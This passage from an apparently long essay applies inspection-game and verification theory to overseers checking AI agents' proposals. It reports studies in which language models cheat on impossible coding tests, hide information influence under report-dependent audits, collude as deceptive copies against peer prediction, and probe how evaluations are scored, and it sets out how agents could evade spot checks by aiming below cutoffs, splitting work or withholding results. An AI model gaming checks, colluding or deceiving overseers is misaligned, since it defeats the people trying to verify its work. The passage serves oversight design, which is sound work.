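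In Lazear's scheme, the announced exam leaves the other topics untested. Eeckhout and colleagues point out that this is generally not the best policy, because checking the rest at a lower but positive rate can do better. The Belgian police kept one of their radar machines available for unannounced checks.

### How proposers adjust, and what it costs to respond

Once proposers know where the checks fall, they may adjust their proposals to avoid them instead of becoming honest. If the cutoff is fixed, they can aim just below it, so the overseer has to check some of those claims too, which leaves fewer checks for the top claims. Suppose she has been using all ten checks on the ten proposals that score 8 or more. With a penalty of 4, two checks are enough to deter false claims among those ten. The other eight are enough to deter them among as many as 48 proposals just below the cutoff, if a successful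 false claim there gains the proposer about four-fifths as much. But eight of the top ten claims then go unverified, so more honest mistakes get through in the proposals that matter most.

Problems can also move to features that the overseer doesn't examine, as they may have done when Olken's officials gave more jobs to relatives. She can respond by choosing at random which features to examine in each check, but then she examines each feature less often. If she checks half of her shortlist and looks at one of ten features each time, she has only a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw in any given feature. To get back to 20 percent, she has to examine four features per check. Otherwise she has to raise the penalty from 4 to 19.

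Splitting a proposal can have a similar effect. Suppose each of the twenty shortlisted tasks arrives as five separate changes, only one of which is flawed. If she draws her ten checks from the 100 changes, the flawed one has a 10 percent chance of being checked, compared with 50 percent when each task was a single proposal. She can restore the 50 percent chance by drawing whole tasks and reading all their parts. Each check then takes longer, and the agents lose a reason to submit small changes, which are often easier to understand.

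A proposer may also influence which cases come up for a check. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, studied 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two students. Throughout the year, schools tended to punish low-performing students more harshly than high-performing ones, but the gap grew substantially around the state tests, and only in the tested grades. The schools seem to have used discipline to change who sat the test. An agent that decides which of its results to report could similarly keep poor ones from being checked. The overseer can prevent this by listing in advance every task or experiment for which she expects a result and treating a missing result as a failure. This takes extra planning and penalizes an agent that had a good reason to abandon an experiment.

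A proposer that never hears the rule may still learn it from repeated outcomes. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play an inspection game for 150 rounds. Each played an employee who could work or shirk, while a computer program played an employer who tried to anticipate the employee's choices. GPT-5, a model from 2025, earned an average of 26.6 points per round, about as much as the human players. Three other models earned between 14.2 and 18.5. When the researchers told these three to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own, they earned between 22.4 and 27.8. Current models are more capable, so an overseer should expect agents to notice any pattern in her checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation had worked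 hard to find out how it was scored.

The best protection is a rule that still works after proposers have learned it. If the overseer checks proposals at random, at a rate above the deterrence threshold, an agent that works out her rule learns only that it wouldn't gain by lying. On a shortlist of twenty, she needs four or five random checks to deter false claims, and she can't aim those at proposals she suspects. She can use her remaining checks wherever she expects trouble.

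The overseer shouldn't ask a language model to choose at random which proposals to check. *Failure to Mix* (2025) finds that models can work out the correct probabilities in a game but fail to choose according to them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests newer models on a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match, the other wins if they differ, and the best strategy is to choose randomly with unequal probabilities. Reminding the models of their earlier choices didn't solve the problem, and an opponent could still exploit several of them even when they had a tool to help. An ordinary random number generator avoids this weakness with almost no effort.

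### What language models do when they expect a check

Recent experiments show that language models can respond to a warning, although not necessarily for the reason the theory gives. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, 60 programming tasks with tests that no correct program could pass. Any program that passed was therefore a cheat. Ghosh then repeated the tasks with one sentence added to the model's instructions:

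| What the added sentence told the model | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no sentence added) | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The warnings did not make the model worse at ordinary versions of the tasks. But they included no penalty, and the notice about recording didn't include a statement that anyone would look. The plain instruction, which didn't refer to any check, worked at least as well as the warnings. The warnings may therefore have worked mainly by reminding the model what its users wanted. If so, their effect might not depend much on how often anyone checks.

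Reminders are less reliable across a wider range of models. *CheatBench* (2026), which compares nine AI agents, finds that sentences such as "Don't cheat!" can reduce cheating substantially but do not end it. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher for cheating when told to submit its own work. Agents also cheated no less often in episodes where they said they suspected a test of their honesty. That comparison is hard to interpret because the tasks with the most obvious chances to cheat may also look the most like tests.

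*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the economic theory by telling models the checking rule. A model answers a question and then reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each piece of information influenced its answer. The researchers can check a report by changing that piece of information three times and counting how often the answer changes. The model loses points based on the squared difference between its report and the result.

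Suppose the overseer mostly checks information that the model reports as important. If a piece of information has a true influence of 0.5 and each check estimates that influence roughly from three trials, a model that reports it honestly loses an average of 0.083 points per check. A model that reports zero is never checked on it and loses nothing. If the overseer instead checks everything at a fixed rate, a model that reports zero loses an average of 0.333 points per check, so it does better by reporting honestly.

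Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly rational agent would do. It reported zero for 37 percent of the factors that mattered when the checks depended on its reports, but was always honest when they didn't. Reserving 10 percent of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the reports was enough to make about 98 percent of its reports honest.

They then offered five language models a menu of possible reports. When the menu stated each report's expected payoff, the models switched almost completely between hiding influence and telling the truth as the rule changed. When the researchers described the rule but left out the payoffs, the models responded much less. They moved in the predicted direction over repeated rounds with feedback, though less sharply. These models could evidently follow an incentive someone had calculated for them, but often didn't calculate it themselves.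 An overseer who wants her announcement to deter such an agent should state the expected gain or loss from a false claim.

None of these experiments varied the stated probability of a check while holding the penalty fixed. A direct test would randomly assign agents to four groups and tell each group a different chance of a check, say 5, 15, 25 or 50 percent, with a penalty that puts the threshold at 20 percent. Cheating should drop sharply between 15 and 25 percent if the agents reason as the theory assumes, but all four groups should cheat about equally often if a warning works only as a reminder.

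Zhang and colleagues' results also qualify the advice to check high claims most often. That advice suits claims that earn a reward, because the extra checks offset the extra reward. In their experiment, reporting an influence earned no reward, so the extra checks only discouraged reporting. The same could happen when an agent volunteers that part of its work is risky. If the overseer checks only the risks that agents report and penalizes what she finds, agents will learn to report fewer risks.

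The 10 percent reserve may be too small for the overseer, however. It works in the experiment because the model loses very little by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of a check outweighs the gain from hiding. An agent with an unsound proposal may gain an approval by hiding a flaw. If the overseer reserved one of her ten checks for a random draw from all 100 proposals, each would have a 1 percent chance of being drawn, and deterrence would require a penalty 99 times the value of an approval.

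## Getting more from each check: partial checks and comparisons between proposers

An AI agent's proposal often contains many claims. For example, an agent might claim that its code change fixes a bug, runs no slower and leaves stored data intact. The overseer may have time to verify only one of these claims. How much she learns from that check depends on what she asks the agent to say first and on whether other agents can tell her what to check.

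### One check on a proposal with several claims

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who has to accept or reject a request that depends on several facts. The speaker knows the facts and wants the request accepted whatever they are. The listener can check only one fact and can punish a lie only by rejecting the request.

Suppose the code change is sound if at least two of its three claims are true, and all eight combinations of true and false are equally likely. If the overseer always checks the first claim and approves the change when it is true, she makes the wrong decision in two of the eight cases, or 25 percent of the time. She does better to ask the agent to name two claims that are true, check one of the two at random, and approve the change if that claim holds:

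| True claims | Share of changes | Chance of approval | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 4/8 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| None | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

This rule is wrong 3/16 of the time, or about 19 percent, and no rule can do better. This follows from comparing a sound change for which only claims 1 and 2 are true with two unsound changes, the first with only claim 1 true and the second with only claim 2 true. The agents behind the unsound changes can say whatever the agent behind the sound one would say. Checking claim 1 exposes only the second unsound change, and checking claim 2 exposes only the first. The chances of a wrong decision on these three changes therefore add up to at least 1. There are three such groups, and each unsound change belongs to two of them, so the expected number of errors over the eight cases is at least 1.5.

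Any rule without the random choice errs at least 25 percent of the time here. In other cases, the best rule lets the agent choose what to have checked. Suppose a proposal has two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and is sound if they add up to at least 1. The best rule is to ask the agent to identify a score of at least 2/3 and check that one. The overseer then errs 1/6 of the time, compared with 1/4 if she ignores what the agent says or checks one of its two claimed scores at random.

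These rules are easier to keep than the ones that make everyone honest. In the three-claim example, an agent with one true claim keeps lying, because lying works half the time and admitting the truth never works. When an agent names two claims, the change has at least a 3/7 chance of being unsound, so the overseer wants to check, and she has no reason to prefer one claim to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when a proposal has two features, there is always a best rule that the overseer would follow without committing to it in advance.

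A penalty for getting caught would remove the errors. If an agent's proposal contains one true claim and one false one, a single random check has a 50 percent chance of finding the false claim, which is enough to deter the agent if the penalty is worth at least as much as the approval. Longer proposals need a larger penalty because one check is less likely to find the one false claim.

### When one check can reveal everything

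The errors above arise partly because the overseer can only approve or reject. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, consider a sender whose reward rises with the receiver's opinion of him, such as a job candidate whose salary depends on his skills. They find that a single random check can often reveal everything the sender knows.

Suppose an agent receives an hour of computing time for each point it claims for its proposal's accuracy and savings. The true scores are 6 and 2. The overseer checks each score with a probability equal to its share of the claimed total, and gives nothing if a check exposes a false score. If the agent is honest, the overseer checks accuracy 75 percent of the time and savings 25 percent of the time, and the agent gets eight hours either way. If the agent claims 6 and 6, she checks each score 50 percent of the time, so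 it gets twelve hours half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of six.

Inflating the savings score further wouldn't help. If the agent claims *s* for savings, the lie goes undetected with probability 6/(6 + *s*), and the agent then earns 6 + *s*, so it earns 6 on average whatever *s* is. This is less than it would earn by telling the truth, because it loses the credit for its real savings.

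The same reasoning works for a proposal with any number of claims. Suppose there are ten, each worth 1, and one is false. The agent gains 1 if the lie goes undetected, and the penalty if it is caught is losing the credit for the nine true claims. The deterrence threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, which is also the chance that a single random check finds the lie.

But the rule works only for some kinds of reward. With two features, the reward for having both must be no larger than the sum of the rewards for having each one alone. Rewarding the total score or only the higher score meets this condition, but rewarding only the lower score does not. If only the lower score is rewarded, an agent with scores of 6 and 0 would earn nothing by being honest and 6 by claiming 6 and 6. To deter it, the overseer would have to be certain to check the second score, but to deter an agent with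 0 and 6, she would have to be certain to check the first, and she can't do both. The same problem arises when approval requires several claims to be true, which is why Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can't avoid errors.

An overseer can get more from a check by rewarding the parts of a proposal separately. This is reasonable for a report with ten independent findings, but not for a change to a payment system, where nobody wants to give partial credit for a change that is fast but insecure.

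The agent also has to want the overseer to think well of its work. Carroll and Egorov point out that their result fails for a candidate who would save more effort by seeming unskilled than he would lose in pay. An AI agent that could get easier tasks by understating its abilities would pose the same problem. Dislike of risk strengthens the result, because lying replaces a certain reward with a gamble.

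A rule that gives the agent nothing if there is any discrepancy punishes honest mistakes harshly. Carroll and Egorov offer a gentler version, in which the agent states only the ratio of its scores, here 3 to 1, and the ratio sets the odds of each check. If the overseer finds 6 for accuracy, she infers 2 for savings. If the agent had said 1 to 1, she would infer a total of 12 half the time and 4 half the time, which averages to the true total of 8. A small mistake by the agent now leads only to a small mistake by the overseer. She also has a reason to check, because she doesn't know the total until she does. But an agent indifferent to risk earns the same whatever ratio it states, so it has no positive reason to be honest.

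### A trial with checkable claims

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tried partial checks on two AI agents running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model. One agent, the trader, proposed financial positions, and the other, the risk manager, approved or rejected them. With each proposal, the trader sent a short explanation and fixed-format claims about its intent, its compliance with two risk limits and its confidence. The risk manager audited a proposal with probability *q*, testing up to four claims. In the standard set-up, the trader earned 1 for an approval and lost 2 if it failed an audit.

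About half the proposals were borderline, meaning they complied with the limits by a margin of no more than 8 percent. When the trader sent claims, the risk manager approved more than 96 percent of the borderline proposals, whatever the value of *q*. When the trader sent only the proposed action, the risk manager approved about 9 percent of them when it audited nothing and none when it audited everything. In this comparison, fewer than 1 percent of the approved proposals broke the limits.

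Much of the gain from the claims results from the risk manager's instructions to reject borderline proposals that came without claims. Every borderline proposal complied with the limits, so the risk manager could have correctly approved them all without claims. A harder test would include proposals that narrowly break the limits.

The results also don't show that audits deterred lying. Bad approvals were already below 1 percent with no audits. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, the deterrence threshold is 1/3, so auditing 30 percent of proposals falls just short even if an audit always catches a lie. Bańka and Chudziak then raised the reward to 2 and cut the penalty to 1, which raised the threshold to 2/3, but only 0.4 percent of approvals were bad at the same audit rate. A trader that responded to these incentives as the theory assumes would have lied much more.

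Bad approvals stayed at 0.6 percent when each audit tested just one claim, and were 1.0 percent when audits tested all four. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this to deterrence, but a likelier explanation is that this trader seldom tried to deceive. If one of a proposal's four claims is false, auditing 30 percent of proposals and testing one claim each time has only a 7.5 percent chance of catching it. Deterrence would then require a penalty more than twelve times the reward, and the largest penalty in any of the tests was four times the reward.

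Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that their audits are always correct and that each interaction happens only once. They also didn't test ordinary prose explanations without the formatted claims, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the format from that of the extra information.

### Paying reviewers to agree

When the overseer can't spare a check for a proposal, she can ask other agents to review it, but she has to give them a reason to do so carefully. *Peer prediction* does this by rewarding each reviewer according to how its report compares with other reviewers' reports, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

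Reviewers can agree without being right. Suppose half of all proposals are sound and two agents review each one. A careful review is right 80 percent of the time, and the two agents' errors are independent. Each agent earns 1 when the two reports match, and the effort of reading carefully is equivalent to losing 0.03. If both read carefully, they match 68 percent of the time. If both call long proposals sound and short ones unsound, they match every time, with no effort.

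*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this problem in courses where students grade one another's essays. Students could base their grades on an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors, which they can see at a glance. The paper proves that if a scheme bases rewards only on reviewers' reports, and its designer doesn't know how the reviewers' information is distributed, the scheme can't guarantee that honest, careful work is the equilibrium that rewards them most.

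An obvious remedy is to add spot checks, in which a trusted person grades some of the essays. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. The simpler one pays a reviewer a fixed reward unless there is a check, and otherwise pays according to whether its report matches the check. In the example, a careful review matches 80 percent of the time and a report based on length 50 percent of the time. If the overseer checks with probability *p*, careful reading is worthwhile when

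0.3*p* ≥ 0.03,

or *p* ≥ 0.1. Ten checks on 100 proposals are enough.

The other way is to use peer prediction for the proposals that she doesn't check. For careful reading to pay the group better than judging by length, she then needs

0.8*p* + 0.68(1 − *p*) − 0.03 ≥ 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* ≥ 0.56. She now needs 57 checks instead of ten, because the reward for agreement favors judging by length and the checks have to outweigh it.

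Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, none of the many existing peer-prediction schemes they examine reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the reviewers' best equilibrium. The fixed reward also gives a stronger guarantee, because each reviewer does best to be careful whatever the others do.

This comparison sets a high standard for peer prediction. If both agents in the example start out reading carefully, neither gains by switching to relying on length alone, even without checks. The outcome then depends on which equilibrium the agents settle on. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) cites some experiments in which people reported honestly and others in which they settled on uninformative agreement. Copies of one AI model may settle especially easily on the same superficial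 cue, since they have learned the same habits.

An overseer could also arrange the reviewers in layers. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others in which trusted graders check the top layer of students, and each lower layer is judged against the one above it. If the checks at the top give enough incentive, honesty is the only equilibrium. But every student has to know which layer they are in.

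### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The method rewards an answer for helping to predict other participants' answers, even if it doesn't match them. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of another participant's answer before and after seeing the answer under review. The score is the change in the natural logarithm of that probability. An answer that raises the estimate from 10 to 40 percent scores 1.39, and one that lowers it from 10 to 5 percent scores −0.69.

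In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly worked less well.

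The method separated honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself and must rely on what the participants tell it, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. Direct judging, by contrast, scored worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

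Peer prediction also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities, and negative in general knowledge. An overseer would therefore need to test the method on questions with known answers in her own field.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if all the models share the same background beliefs. But their proof assumes that each participant has a single private answer, whereas Gao and colleagues' objection depends on reviewers also having a cue that is easy to observe. The experiments are encouraging about models that lie separately, but they don't rule out that training could lead many models to use the same cue.

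### Using an opponent to choose the check

A reviewer can be more useful if it tells the overseer where to look instead of giving a verdict. In a debate, one agent defends a proposal and another attacks it, while a person judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for AI systems in 2018. Qiu and colleagues group it with methods for supervising models that can outwit their evaluators.

A debate can reduce a large dispute to one checkable claim. Suppose a proposal rests on a chain of 64 steps, one of which is false. The defender states what the first half of the chain establishes, and the opponent says which half contains the error. They repeat this with the half the opponent picked, and after six rounds a single step remains for the overseer to check. Checking one step at random would find the error with probability 1/64.

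An informed opponent also removes the errors in Glazer and Rubinstein's three-claim example. The agent names two claims, the opponent says which of them is false, and the overseer checks that one. If only one of the three claims is true, at least one of the two named claims is false, and the check exposes it. If the change is sound, both named claims are true and the opponent's objection fails. The error rate falls from 3/16 to zero, still with a single check.

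This depends on whether the opponent can find the flaw. If the opponent finds flaws half the time, a penalty equal to the value of approval is still enough to deter a deliberate lie, but the opponent misses half the honest mistakes. A long argument can also contain an error that neither side can find. And some proposals don't divide into steps, because the problem lies in how the parts work together.

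The opponent also needs a reason not to object to everything. If it earns 1 for each successful objection and loses nothing for a failed one, it will object to all 100 proposals, and the overseer will have ten checks for 100 disputes. If it loses 4 for a failed objection, it gains on average only from objections it is more than 80 percent sure will succeed. That saves checks, but the opponent will then not report a serious flaw that it only suspects.

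Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between more persuasive language models led judges to more truthful answers. This supports the idea that an opponent can help a less informed judge. But an overseer with ten checks also needs to know how often the disputed claim is the one that matters.

### When disagreement should trigger a check

The overseer could skip the debate and simply check the proposals on which reviewers disagree. Suppose two agents judge 100 proposals and each is wrong about 20 of them. Where they disagree, one must be wrong, and without a check the overseer picks between them at random. She makes 20 errors on average before any checks. The table shows what happens if she uses ten checks on disagreements first and then on randomly chosen proposals where the agents agree:

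| Proposals that both agents misjudge | Disagreements | Share of agreed judgments that are wrong | Errors that ten checks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 32 | 6% | 5 |
| 15 | 10 | 17% | 5 |
| 18 | 4 | 19% | 3.1 |
| 20 (identical errors) | 0 | 20% | 2 |

Ten random checks would correct two errors, so disagreement is a useful guide to what to check when the agents' errors are independent. It is just as useful when the agents share three-quarters of their errors, because there are still ten disagreements to check. But an agreed judgment is then almost as likely to be wrong as a single agent's judgment, and an overseer who treats agreed judgments as safe will miss fifteen errors. When the agents make identical errors, they never disagree, and the overseer might as well check at random.

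Agents can also collude, endorsing one another's unsound work to get their own proposals approved. A rule that checks only disputed proposals will never expose them. Even a reviewer that isn't colluding may learn not to object if objecting brings scrutiny to its own work.

Qiu and colleagues found signs of this danger in a test with four copies of one model, some instructed to deceive. With an expert about the same size as the participants, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better against two deceivers, but results were mixed against three. They leave protection against collusion as an open problem.

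The overseer therefore has to check some proposals on which everyone agrees. She can use the four random checks that are enough to deter false claims on her shortlist of twenty, which leaves six for disputes. The penalty should also apply to agents that endorsed the false claim, or they have no reason to stop endorsing such claims. Over many batches, she will learn from the random checks how often the agents are wrong together.

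Unusually high agreement between reviewers can be a reason for more checks. Two careful reviewers with independent errors, each right 80 percent of the time, should agree on about 68 proposals in 100. If they start agreeing on 95, they may have improved, but they may also be copying each other or relying on the same cue. Gao and colleagues suggest that basing the chance of a check on the reports could make uninformative agreement easier to detect and punish. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown) later showed that this approach reduces the work of trusted graders in courses with two possible grades.

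## Rational inattention: when the overseer reads some proposals lightly and others not at all

Most reviewers read a proposal rather than running a fixed check on it and recording the result. They can skim, look only for signs of disaster, or stop as soon as they have seen enough. Models of rational inattention describe this kind of reading. The overseer announces no checking rule and reads each proposal only as closely as she expects will be worthwhile.

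Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention* that the theory differs from other models of costly information because a person can choose what kind of information to get. Weitzman's searcher sees exactly what is inside a box when she opens it, whereas an inattentive reader could use less attention and learn only that a proposal is probably worth having.

### The cost of attention

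The usual measure of attention comes from the economist Christopher Sims, who borrowed it from information theory. If a proposal is good with probability *q*, the overseer's uncertainty about it is its *entropy*,

*H*(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

Her uncertainty is 0.69 when the odds are even and zero when she is certain. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which reading reduces her uncertainty, and her cost is *λ* times that amount. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, explain that if she learns by asking well-chosen yes-or-no questions, the cost is proportional to the number she expects to ask. With *λ* = 2, settling a question with even odds costs 1.39, and settling one on which she is already 80 percent sure costs 1.00.

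This measure makes light reading look very effective. In the running example, when everyone claims a 10, ten full checks remove about 6.1 units of uncertainty, and about eight of the overseer's twenty approvals are sound. If she could spread the same 6.1 units optimally over all 100 proposals, she would approve 42 percent of the 30 sound ones and 10 percent of the 70 unsound ones, so nearly 13 of her twenty approvals would be sound. But this works only if each glance is a little informative, and it won't be if a flaw takes forty minutes to find.

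### How prior beliefs affect the choice

Matějka and McKay work out how a person with this cost chooses among several options. If the true values are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, she picks option *i* with probability

*P*ᵢ(*v*) = *P*ᵢ⁰ e^(*v*ᵢ/*λ*) / Σⱼ *P*ⱼ⁰ e^(*v*ⱼ/*λ*).

Here *P*ᵢ⁰ is the probability that she picks option *i*, averaged over all the values the options might have. It depends on her prior beliefs and on *λ*, but not on the actual values. The exponential terms account for what she learns by reading. When *λ* is small, the true values dominate and she almost always picks the best option. When *λ* is large, she relies mostly on her prior beliefs, so a poor proposal from a trusted agent can beat a better one from an agent she doubts.

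The overseer is more likely to make mistakes on borderline proposals. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. The employer seldom rejects an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, but often errs about borderline applicants, where errors matter least.

Some of the *P*ᵢ⁰ may be zero. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, call the options with positive *P*ᵢ⁰ the *consideration set*. The person never chooses an option outside this set and spends no attention finding out whether she should.

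In one of their examples, exactly one of ten options is good. Suppose these are ten designs by AI agents, the working one is worth 1 and *λ* is 1. The overseer thinks the first design has a 22 percent chance of being the working one, and each later design is 80 percent as likely as the one before. She considers only the first three. She picks the first 54 percent of the time, the second 32 percent and the third 14 percent, and her pick works about 31 percent of the time. The working design has a 45 percent chance of being among the seven she never examines.

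Making attention easier, by lowering *λ*, can remove options from the set a person considers as well as add them. Caplin and colleagues also consider a safe option worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. At *λ* = 30, the person takes the safe option without investigating. At *λ* = 2, she considers only the risky ones, because at least one is probably worth 10 and attention is now easy enough for her to look for it. At *λ* = 1, she considers the safe option again, alongside the risky ones, because she can now recognise the rare case in which all five risky options are worthless.

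### When to approve without reading

Suppose the overseer has to approve or reject a single proposal. Approving a good proposal is worth 1 to her, approving a bad one does 5 units of harm, and rejecting either brings 0. If she couldn't read the proposal, she would approve it whenever the chance that it is good, *q*, exceeded 5/6, or 83.3 percent.

Since she can read, she has to ask whether it is worth looking for a reason to reject. Compared with approving, rejection loses her 1 if the proposal is good and saves her 5 if it is bad. Caplin and colleagues' test for leaving an option out of the consideration set compares these differences after dividing them by *λ* and taking exponentials. She should approve without reading if

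*q* e^(−1/*λ*) + (1 − *q*) e^(5/*λ*) ≤ 1.

With *λ* = 2, this becomes 0.607*q* + 12.18(1 − *q*) ≤ 1, which gives *q* ≥ 11.18/11.58, or about 96.6 percent. Reversing the signs of the exponents gives the test for rejecting without reading, which she should do if *q* is below 58.6 percent.

Between these limits she reads, but not thoroughly. At *q* = 0.8, finding out for certain whether the proposal is good would cost her 1.00 and bring 0.80 on average, so full verification isn't worth it. The best light reading costs 0.24 and brings 0.45. The choice formula gives these approval rates:

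| Share of the agent's proposals that are good | Approval rate, good proposals | Approval rate, bad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 41% | 3% |
| 80% | 68% | 10% |
| 90% | 89% | 28% |
| 95% | 97% | 65% |
| 97% | 100% | 100% |

A bad proposal from an agent with a 95 percent record gets through about two-thirds of the time, even though the overseer still reads that agent's work. Whenever she reads a proposal, she approves it once she is 96.6 percent sure it is good and rejects it once her confidence falls to 58.6 percent. A better record starts her closer to the approval level, so she needs less evidence to approve.

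Both limits move with the cost of attention and the harm a bad proposal does:

| *λ* | Harm from a bad proposal | Rejects unread below | Approves unread above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 36.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 58.6% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 74.1% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 60.5% | 99.7% |

As attention becomes scarcer, the two limits move toward 83.3 percent, the cutoff she would use if she read nothing. An overseer with more work therefore becomes more trusting of agents with good records and more dismissive of the others.

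### What a good record allows

Suppose an agent's proposals are good 99 percent of the time. The overseer approves them all unread and gets 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 per proposal on average. If the agent now takes less care and only 97 percent are good, she still approves them all, so the agent loses nothing, but her average falls to 0.82.

If good work takes any effort, an agent that responds to its chances of approval will let its share of good proposals fall to 96.6 percent or lower. Above that point careful work earns it nothing extra, and just below it careful work earns very little. At 96 percent, the overseer approves 99 percent of the good proposals and 84 percent of the bad ones, so careful work raises the chance of approval by 0.15. If the agent values the effort it would save at 0.15 of an approval, the share can settle at about this level. As in the inspection game, the overseer then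 reads just enough to leave the agent indifferent between careful and careless work.

Quality could fall further in practice. The calculation assumes that she knows the agent's current record, but an overseer who has stopped reading learns of a decline only when approved work fails. If an agent's record is below 58.6 percent, she rejects all its proposals, good or bad, so improving its work won't win it approvals until something else raises her opinion of it.

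*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) finds the same three zones in a model of scientific papers where each check has a cost and reveals with certainty whether the paper is correct. If a correct paper is worth *V*, an incorrect one does damage *D* and a check costs *c*, readers ignore authors who are right less often than *c*/*V*, trust those who are right at least 1 − *c*/*D* of the time, and check the rest. With *V* = 1, *D* = 5 and *c* = 0.5, they check authors who are right between 50 and 90 percent of the time.

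AI makes papers easier to write, so more of them compete for the same attention, and a check must be worth more to justify the attention it takes. At *c* = 0.8, readers check only authors with records between 80 and 84 percent. As the work of writing falls to zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks, and readers decide by reputation alone. The range of records that readers check widens again if AI reduces the work of checking by a larger proportion than the work of writing.

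Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees' recommendations varied widely with the author named on a paper. When only its Nobel laureate author was listed, 23 percent of referees recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent when the paper was anonymous and 65 percent when only a junior co-author was listed. In Kuhle's model, authors choose how much to write but not how carefully, so the model leaves out the possibility that trusted authors may let quality decline.

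### Writing for an inattentive reader

A proposer can also influence how closely the overseer reads by deciding what to tell her. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, study a sender that chooses how to report what it knows to a reader who must spend effort to take in the report. Even a sender that wants the reader to decide well may do better to withhold some detail.

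Suppose proposals are equally likely to be worth 15, 5, −5 or −15, and *λ* is 2. If a loyal agent reports the exact value, the overseer rarely misjudges the large proposals, but she reads the small ones less carefully and gets 7.6 percent of them wrong. If the agent reports only "approve" or "reject", the average gain or loss at stake is 10 for either verdict, so she reads every report with the care that calls for and gets only 0.7 percent of all proposals wrong. Her average loss from mistakes falls from 0.19 to 0.07.

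This takes more attention from her, and her effort rises from 1.11 to 1.31. Once we count that effort, she was slightly better off with the detail. Withholding the detail therefore suits an organisation that cares about the decisions and doesn't bear the effort itself.

Bloedel and Segal find that the loyal sender should give a plain verdict when the stakes are high and full detail when they are low. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that the sender gives a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the reader learn for herself. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, however, Bloedel and Segal (2019) show that full detail is best if there are only two possibilities, such as good and bad, or if the reader has a fixed amount of attention and loses nothing by using it.

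A proposer that tries to get every proposal approved can use detail to distract the overseer. Suppose half of its proposals are worth 10, a quarter are worth −5 and a quarter are worth −15. If it reports only whether each one is good or bad, the overseer approves 0.7 percent of the bad ones. If it truthfully separates the −5s from the −15s, she takes less care over the −5s and approves 8 percent of them, which raises her approval rate for all bad proposals to about 4 percent. An overseer can guard against this by asking the proposer for a verdict in a fixed format before any detail.

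These results assume that the sender commits to a way of reporting and follows it. Without that commitment, even a loyal agent has an incentive to exaggerate, because the overseer reads more carefully when she thinks more is at stake. The agent would describe every good proposal as a 15, and she would learn at most whether to approve.

*Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) models a reader who either takes in the whole message or misses it, and more effort makes her more likely to take it in. The sender, who wants approval, therefore has to make the message worth reading before it can persuade her.

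In a simple version, proposals are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the overseer has an alternative worth 0.7. If reading takes no effort, an agent can label everything above 0.4 "strong". Strong proposals are then worth exactly 0.7 on average, so she is just willing to approve them, and 60 percent of proposals are approved. But she gains nothing by reading the label, so if the effort of reading lowers her payoff by even 0.02, she won't read it. The agent then has to raise the cutoff to about 0.48, and she approves 52 percent of proposals. If reading lowers her payoff by more than 0.045, no label is worth reading and she keeps her alternative.

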